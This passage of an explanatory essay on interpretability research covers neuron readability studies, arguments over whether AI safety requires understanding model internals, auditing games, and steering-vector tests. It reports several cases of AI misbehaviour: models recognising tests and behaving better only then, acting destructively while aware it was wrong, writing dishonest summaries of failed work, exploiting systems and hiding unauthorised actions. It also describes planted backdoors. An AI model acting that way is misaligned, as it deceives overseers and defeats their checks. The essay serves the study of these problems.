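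Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. But they usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, although most of those neurons had to do with related concepts.

Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the residual stream, the running list of numbers that every layer reads from and adds to. All the layers share this list, so there is more need to save space in it. Linsefors argues that if the neurons were in superposition as well, interference would create too much noise. This prediction is based partly on work with small artificial networks. If it is right, Cammarata could be correct about neurons, but researchers would still need something like a sparse autoencoder to read the information that passes between them.

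### Goodfire's measurements

Cammarata's essay promised a technical paper, which Goodfire published on November 10, 2026. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) has five authors, including Cammarata, and studies another Qwen model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a mixture-of-experts model, which has many separate groups of neurons ("experts") and sends each token to only a few of them.

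They first set the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero at each step. The model's loss rose by only 2.9%, so its predictions seem to depend mostly on the few neurons that are strongly active at any moment. They then traced what activated each neuron and how its output affected later neurons. Most neurons had a single role or one dominant role, though some were "genuinely polysemantic".

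Finally, AI agents wrote a description of each neuron, and Tigges and colleagues tested how much someone could do with it.

- A second AI model used the description to predict whether the neuron would be active in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- The researchers removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with guesses based on the description. This undid 73% of the damage that they could have undone.
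- Using the description, an AI model wrote texts that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The replacement test is the most demanding, because a vague description doesn't specify how strongly the neuron should respond to each word. The 95% on the first test is less impressive than it looks, because the description "Colorado" will separate passages about Colorado from random text even if the neuron responds to mountains or to any western state. To rule that out, the comparison would have to include passages about the Alps and Utah.

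testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks which texts these results rest on. A theory of a model is most valuable where the model might do something unexpected, so the post proposes trying the descriptions on nonsense, on malicious prompts, and on patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the first measurement on 23 open models of various sizes, counting how many neurons each model had to keep for every token if loss was allowed to rise by the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose with size in the other three families of ordinary, non-expert models, though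 by much less in some of them.

Reading the 286,000 neuron descriptions for a single token, at one per second, would take a person more than three days without sleep. Goodfire used AI agents to write descriptions, and agents could also read them, but researchers would then need a way to check the agents' summaries, since no person could read all the descriptions behind them.

Goodfire's figure also leaves out the "shared expert", a group of neurons that the model uses for every token. inneratom-ai calculate that including it raises the share of active neurons the model keeps under Goodfire's rule from about 8% to about 18%. Ranking all the active neurons together brings the share needed down to 12%. These corrections make the result less dramatic but don't overturn it, since the model can still do without most of its activations. inneratom-ai plan another study to test the claim that 90%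 of neuron poles have one main function.

### How 90% and 0.01% can both be right

Other specialists were much less impressed by Cammarata's essay than the public was. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford University told MIT Technology Review that it was little more than a hunch and made the underlying problems no easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that studies the theory of explaining neural networks, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, and he thought the essay gave the public an unrealistic impression. Nanda, who now works at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026) reports that he thinks the claim uses the word "readable" too loosely.

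Potts was responding to the essay, three weeks before the technical paper appeared. The paper answers only part of his objection, by providing measurements that other people have begun to repeat. Cammarata himself told MIT Technology Review that some people had taken his claims too far, that he was not offering a full solution, and that it was still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

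Hilton's 0.01% doesn't contradict Cammarata's 90%, because the two are shares of different things. Cammarata counts neurons that have one main job, while Hilton refers to how much of the model's working people understand. Someone can know the job of every part without understanding how the parts produce the result. In the addition example, someone could label one feature "near 92" and another "ends in 5" without knowing that the model combines them to get 95. The labels leave out the weights, which determine how strongly each neuron affects the others.

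Small errors in the labels can also compound. Replacing one neuron with its description undoes 73% of the damage. If a calculation passed through four neurons replaced this way, and each preserved 73% of the effect, about 28% would survive. After ten neurons, about 4% would. Real errors may partly cancel out or be worse than this, and researchers can find out only by replacing many neurons at once.

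Bushnaq's way of measuring autoencoders could produce a figure as low as Hilton's. Suppose researchers replaced every part of a language model with what their explanations predict it should do, and the result predicted text only as well as a model trained with one ten-thousandth of the computing power. By that measure they would have explained 0.01% of the model, even if 90% of its neurons had accurate labels. Hilton may have reached the number differently, but readers need to know what either percentage measures before they can interpret it.

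### What a complete explanation would have to do

Such a replacement could also test whether an explanation is complete. Researchers would describe what every part of the model does, including the attention layers, and use only those descriptions to predict the model's outputs on new texts. If the predictions were as good as the model's own outputs, the descriptions would have left out nothing that mattered for those texts. The explanation of the modular addition network came close to passing this test, because the network's accuracy stayed the same when formulas replaced most of its neurons. Goodfire's 73% comes from a similar test, but for one neuron at a time and only where the neuron is strongly active.

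Testing the descriptions only on ordinary texts would not be enough, for the same reason that a held-out test can miss a shortcut. The descriptions might work on news articles but fail on the strange prompts where people most want to know what a model will do. They should also predict what happens when researchers alter the model's internal workings. If, according to an explanation, a certain group of neurons computes the last digit of a sum, then switching off that group should disrupt the last digit but not the approximate size of the answer.

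A perfect copy of the model would pass both of these tests without explaining anything, so the explanation must also be simpler than the model. A complete explanation may never be that simple, because a language model stores millions of separate facts and the explanation would have to list them all. Researchers might still find a short account of how the model looks up a fact, even if the list of facts is very long.

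For partial explanations, testingthewaters suggests a simpler standard, that an explanation should help people predict more about what the model will do than they could from reading the prompt. Knowing that a neuron for Colorado is active in a text about Colorado helps very little. The account of how Claude adds 36 + 59 by two paths is more useful. Someone who saw only the prompt, or asked Claude, would expect it to carry the 1, and forgetting to carry would give 85. The two-path account implies that a mistake in the rough estimate could also give 105, which researchers can check by interfering with the features that make the estimate.

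## Does the safety of the most capable models depend on understanding them?

Anyone with a calculator can check Claude's sums, but it is harder to tell whether a very capable model might deceive people or misuse the computers it can access. Developers have to judge this before releasing the model. Some researchers think tests alone can't answer the question, so people will have to understand how such models work. Others think full understanding is unrealistic and that developers can manage without it.

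### Why passing tests may not be enough

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argues for understanding how AI systems work in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He expects these systems to become central to the economy and national security, and considers it "basically unacceptable for humanity to be totally ignorant of how they work".

1. Tests show how a model behaves in a small sample of the situations it will meet.
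2. A capable model may recognise a test and behave better than it would otherwise.
3. Passing the tests is therefore weak evidence about how the model will behave in use.
4. Only knowledge of how the model works can fill the gap.

Ordinary testing has missed serious problems before. In April 2025 an update made ChatGPT flatter its users excessively and urge them to act on impulse. OpenAI had tested the update, but Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* points out that the fault was discovered only when users complained. Rare failures are even easier to miss. If a model passes 10,000 tests in a row, its true failure rate is probably below 0.03%. A rate just under that would produce nearly 300,000 failures in a billion conversations, even if the conversations were exactly like the tests.

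A trial of Hinton's machine surgeon would have the same weakness, but a language model, unlike the surgeon, might act more carefully because it was in a trial. Amodei compares looking for deceit in a model's behaviour to asking someone whether they are a terrorist.

Suppose a model misbehaves in a share m of the situations it takes to be real, never misbehaves when it recognises a test, and recognises a share r of tests. Its chance of passing n independent tests is

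(1 − m(1 − r))ⁿ

With m at 1% and 1,000 tests, the results are:

| Share of tests the model recognises (r) | Chance that it passes all 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0% | about 0.004% |
| 90% | about 37% |
| 99% | about 90% |
| 100% | 100% |

The model is equally dangerous in every row, since it misbehaves in 1% of real situations. Running more tests helps unless the model recognises them all as tests.

Amodei wants interpretability to serve as an independent check, like a held-out test. Training rewards a model for appearing to behave well, which may teach it good behaviour or only the appearance. Inspecting the model's internal activity could show which it learned, if nobody has trained it to pass the inspection. He therefore advises developers not to train models on inspection results, and not to use those results too often to adjust training.

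The last step of the argument is the most doubtful, because developers can also make tests more realistic, monitor models in use, limit what they can access, or decide not to release them. Amodei agrees that interpretability is not the only way to reduce the risk. Developers can also read the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, but Jack Lindsey of Anthropic warns in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that this is becoming a less dependable substitute for examining a model's internals.

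### Olah's hopes for the field

Amodei's plans build on the work of Chris Olah, who co-founded Distill and Anthropic. In 2019, when Olah led an interpretability team at OpenAI, Evan Hubinger described Olah's thinking in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*. Olah mainly hoped that developers would inspect each model before using it. If it had learned something dangerous, they could discard it and train another.

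To measure progress, his team used an "auditing game". One researcher secretly alters a network, for example so that it classifies any picture containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. Another researcher has to use interpretability tools to work out what changed, without seeing the network's mistakes.

Anthropic later tried a similar exercise with a language model. Amodei reports that one team planted a fault and several other teams found it, some with the help of interpretability tools. That is encouraging, but the teams knew there was a fault, and the result doesn't show that they needed the tools to find it.

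Discarding bad models also works only if inspections rarely miss one. Suppose nine out of ten training runs produce a dangerous model, and an inspection catches 90% of the dangerous models and approves all the safe ones. Out of 100 models, 9 dangerous ones and 10 safe ones would pass, so a developer who kept retraining until a model passed would have nearly a 50% chance of ending up with a dangerous one.

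Olah also hoped that interpretability would change what machine learning researchers value. He thought they mostly tried things until a benchmark score went up. He wanted them to improve models by working out why existing ones behaved as they did, and he wanted a large part of the field to study models instead of building new ones. He compared machine learning to bridge-building. People who have only seen bridges made by piling up wood may not realise what could go wrong with a bigger one. Once they have seen an engineer analyse a structure, they will notice when nobody has done so.

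Distill was part of this plan, because researchers needed publications to build careers on such work. Olah also suggested recruiting neuroscientists and systems biologists, who already knew how to study complicated networks that nobody had designed. He accepted that better understanding would probably speed up the development of more powerful AI, but thought the benefits would outweigh this.

According to Hubinger, Olah thought people could use interpretability tools during training to reward a model for reaching its answers in the right way, much as teachers ask students to show their work. Amodei later warned against this idea. Olah and his co-authors saw the danger that a model might learn to look right to the tools without being right. A developer who uses a tool this way may get a better model, but can no longer use that tool as an independent check.

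### Microscope AI

Most AI companies now build agents, which take actions to achieve a goal. Olah described an alternative that his colleague Nick Cammarata named "microscope AI". Researchers would train a model to predict data, look inside it to find out what it had learned, and use that knowledge themselves. The model would never act in the world, and people would not need to rely on its answers.

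A microscope version of Google Translate, for example, would give people the knowledge of grammar and vocabulary that the system had picked up from its training text, instead of translations. Researchers have done this on a small scale by teaching grandmasters ideas from AlphaZero and by extracting Newton's law of gravitation from a network trained on the movements of planets.

Using a model as a microscope would avoid many of the dangers of releasing a model that nobody fully understands, but it requires more understanding than inspecting the model for faults does. Someone who can explain only a tenth of a model may still find a dangerous fault in that tenth, but people using the model as a microscope learn nothing from the nine tenths they can't explain.

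Olah thought microscopes were unlikely to compete with agents, which can do useful work as soon as training ends, and he was relying mostly on his other proposals. Hubinger suggested that a group of developers with a long lead over everyone else might be able to use only microscopes until researchers had learned how to make agents safe. Amodei has a similar hope for interpretability in general. He wants the United States to limit exports of AI chips to China, partly so that American companies could give up some of their lead to work on understanding their models. But he doubts that companies would slow down, even within democratic countries.

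### The case against reverse-engineering

Hendrycks and Hiscott argue against this kind of optimism in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They argue that large models are complex systems, in which huge numbers of parts affect one another weakly. They think it is unrealistic to explain such a model by tracing its neurons and circuits. Similarly, meteorologists don't forecast the weather by following every molecule, and few psychologists explain a person's behaviour neuron by neuron.

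They also see a conflict between detail and brevity. The parameters of an advanced model take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person could keep in mind might take up less than a kilobyte, at least a billion times less. If a description that short captured what the model does, engineers could probably have built a far smaller model in the first place.

This argument counts against a short explanation of a whole model, but Olah never expected one. According to Hubinger, Olah imagined translating a network into code that people could read, perhaps as long as the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system. Nobody keeps the whole kernel in mind, but programmers can read the part they need.

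Hendrycks and Hiscott's point about unusual cases is harder to answer. Much of a model's complexity exists to handle situations that no simple rule covers. A simplified explanation is likely to leave out these situations, where many of the risks lie. An explanation that is right about 99% of a model's behaviour could still miss the behaviour a safety inspector is looking for.

Hendrycks and Hiscott add that interpretability research has a poor record. In 2021 researchers found sentences that seemed to show what a neuron in the language model BERT responded to, but the pattern disappeared when they switched to another dataset. In 2023 a DeepMind team spent months identifying the parts of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, involved in one task. When the team changed the task's format slightly, those parts accounted for less of the model's performance. Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude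 that the returns on interpretability have been "roughly nonexistent" and that plans for AI safety should assume mechanistic interpretability will fail.

But they do want researchers to look inside models. They favour representation engineering, which Hendrycks helped to develop. Researchers find a pattern of activity across many neurons that correlates with a trait such as honesty, and strengthen or weaken it. They can do this without knowing which circuits produce the pattern or how the rest of the model uses it. The disagreement with Amodei is therefore mainly about how detailed researchers' knowledge of a model has to be.

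### What internal analysis has added before release

Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 put both positions to the test. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, describe how the model's rate of misbehaviour on Anthropic's existing safety tests unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and chose the most ethical action when it did. The researchers used a steering vector to find out how it would behave otherwise. The method works like this:

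1. Give the model a pair of prompts, one that suggests a test and one that does not, and record the activations in one of its layers.
2. Subtract one set of activations from the other. The difference, v, is a rough measure of what changes inside the model when it recognises a test.
3. Run the safety tests again. While the model works on them, replace its activations h with h − αv, where α sets the strength of the effect.

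If a layer had two neurons, with activations of (3, 1) for the test prompt and (1, 1) for the other, v would be (2, 0). With α at 1, activations of (4, 5) during a later test would become (2, 5).

After this change, the model misbehaved in roughly 8% of cases. Safety tests put models in unusually tempting situations, so this figure doesn't estimate how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use. It isn't an upper limit either, because the change only partly suppressed the model's recognition of tests. Interfering with a model's activations could also cause bad behaviour by itself. One way to check is to see whether subtracting random vectors of the same size has a similar effect.

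The result is good evidence that a capable model can do well on a safety test because it recognises the test. It also shows that a model's internal activity can reveal something the ordinary score doesn't show. But the researchers did not need to know how the model recognised tests or chose its actions. A simple pattern taken from two prompts worked better than the sparse autoencoders the field had spent years on. Amodei was right that outward behaviour was not enough, but researchers could also develop a useful method without first having a detailed explanation, as Hendrycks and Hiscott had argued.

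Anthropic has since made such analysis a regular part of its system cards, the reports it publishes on new models. The April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview has a separate section on it. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the methods, lists some of the features researchers examined, with labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". Anthropic also looked for signs that the model took a situation to be a test without saying so. The researchers then suppressed those signs to see whether the model behaved differently, as Yalvaçer explains in *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*.

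In its June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Testers could see the actions, but analysis of the model's internals indicated that it was aware they were wrong as it took them. This affects how to fix the behavior. Clearer instructions may help if a model deletes files because it misunderstood an instruction, but they won't help if it already represents the deletion as something it shouldn't do.

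The same card reports how often the model was aware of being graded. According to the marketing blog Digital Applied (2026), Anthropic looked at training episodes in coding tasks where the model had a strong opportunity to exploit the grading, and about 24% of them contained hidden signs that the model was aware of being graded. The model almost never put this awareness into words, so someone who read only its text would have missed nearly all of these cases. The awareness affected how the model presented its work, such as making it hedge more, but not the code itself.

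Ordinary tests still produced useful results. Digital Applied reports that when researchers asked models to summarise coding sessions in which tests had failed and features were missing, the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote dishonest summaries 65.2% of the time and Mythos 5 did so 6.0% of the time. But models can recognise that they are being graded without saying so, which makes it harder to know how much of this improvement would carry over to real work.

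Evidence from a model's internals can also mislead. A feature labeled "avoiding suspicion" may respond to innocent stories about spies too, and a label that fits one kind of text may not fit another. The refusal feature, for example, failed outside chat conversations.

These findings seem to have influenced what Anthropic reports about its models more than whether it releases them. In its later card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low", citing increased uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

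### Two laboratories change course

In January 2025 Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues published *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review of the field's unsolved problems. Its authors included Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind and Jack Lindsey of Anthropic. By the end of 2026 the interpretability teams at both companies had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models.

The DeepMind team announced its change in December 2025, in the same article that described the Sonnet case. The team was disappointed by the progress of the more ambitious work, including its own. Most existing methods also worked poorly on the behaviour that now mattered most, such as long chains of reasoning and actions taken over many steps.

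The DeepMind researchers had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. They measured progress by how accurately an autoencoder rebuilt a model's activations and how few features it used, but they could not say what level of accuracy would be good enough. They learned more by trying to use the autoencoders for something. For example, they predicted that a classifier built from a few readable features would perform better on unfamiliar data than an ordinary one, but this was mostly false. Autoencoders were more useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for, such as a goal that other researchers had hidden in a model.

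The team now judges its work by "proxy tasks", which are practical problems with a measurable result that stand in for a larger aim. For example, someone who wants future models to behave the same way in tests and in use might start by trying to stop a current model from recognizing when it is being tested. The researchers try simple methods first and develop complicated ones only if the simple ones fail. This approach is close to the standard of usefulness that Orgad and colleagues proposed for explanations.

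A proxy task can mislead, as any benchmark can. The team gives the example of a lie detector that works only when a model openly states that it should lie. The detector could score perfectly on a set of such cases and still miss a model that deceives people more carefully.

Lindsey reports a similar change at Anthropic. The team used to aim mainly for a full understanding of how neural networks work. Over the past year it has shifted towards research that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now concentrates on detecting bad intentions that a model does not state and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. It still does some basic research on how models think and how training in one situation affects behaviour in others.

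When Amodei wrote his essay in April 2025, he knew of no solid evidence that models deceived people or sought power in realistic conditions, and he thought interpretability was the most likely way to find it. Lindsey writes that Claude and other systems have since carried out cyber exploits against real people and systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators need to know what a model was "thinking" at the time, and the team has put a lot of work into such investigations. Lindsey also wants interpretability to help developers predict how training will affect whether future models behave as intended.

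In 2025 Amodei set Anthropic the goal that interpretability should "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He was also willing to bet that within five to ten years it would work like a medical scan, able to diagnose a wide range of faults in very advanced models. Lindsey's priorities fit the 2027 goal, and a doctor can use a scan without explaining the whole body. But the scan Amodei describes would have to find faults nobody suspects, which is much harder than explaining an incident afterwards.

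### The case for continuing to aim for full understanding

Many researchers still pursue the older aim. Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering* estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 full-time people work on it, and names Olah and Leo Gao among them.

Their best argument is that partial knowledge of a model can't show that it is safe. A steering vector can expose bad behaviour if researchers know what to look for. If it exposes none, the model may be safe, or they may have chosen the wrong vector. The DeepMind team accepts this limit. It wants to gather evidence about particular incidents and does not expect to prove that a model has no dangerous tendencies. Anyone who wants stronger assurance of safety needs either an account of the model that leaves out nothing important or a way to prevent it from doing harm even if it has such tendencies.

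In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Chris Potts of Stanford University is optimistic about the field. He argues that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists still try to understand. People did not design the procedures that networks learn, but researchers can record every neuron exactly and repeat any experiment as often as they like, which no biologist can do with a brain.

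Demanding quick results could also exclude the most important discoveries. In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one reader asked how Newton or Darwin could have predicted the practical effects of their theories before working them out. The DeepMind team leaves room for research that starts from curiosity, but it aims to limit the first stage to two weeks and then looks for a task that can confirm the result. This approach would suit a study of one odd behaviour better than a search for a new theory of how networks represent knowledge. But Newton had no deadline, whereas a theory of neural networks may come too late to help if companies have already deployed dangerous systems.

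Full understanding may also become harder as models improve. In 2019 Olah expected networks to become easier to interpret as they approached human ability, because weaker ones lack the capacity to form clear concepts. Beyond human ability, he expected them to form concepts that were still clear but unfamiliar to people. The chess network whose deeper layers contained fewer recognisable human concepts may be an early example. If Olah is right, the most capable models, which most need an explanation, will be among the hardest to interpret.

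Hubinger thought that people might still be able to understand such models with AI assistance. Goodfire has taken a step toward this by using AI agents to describe neurons. Researchers could test such assistants with Olah's auditing game, by planting faults in a model and counting how many the assistant finds.
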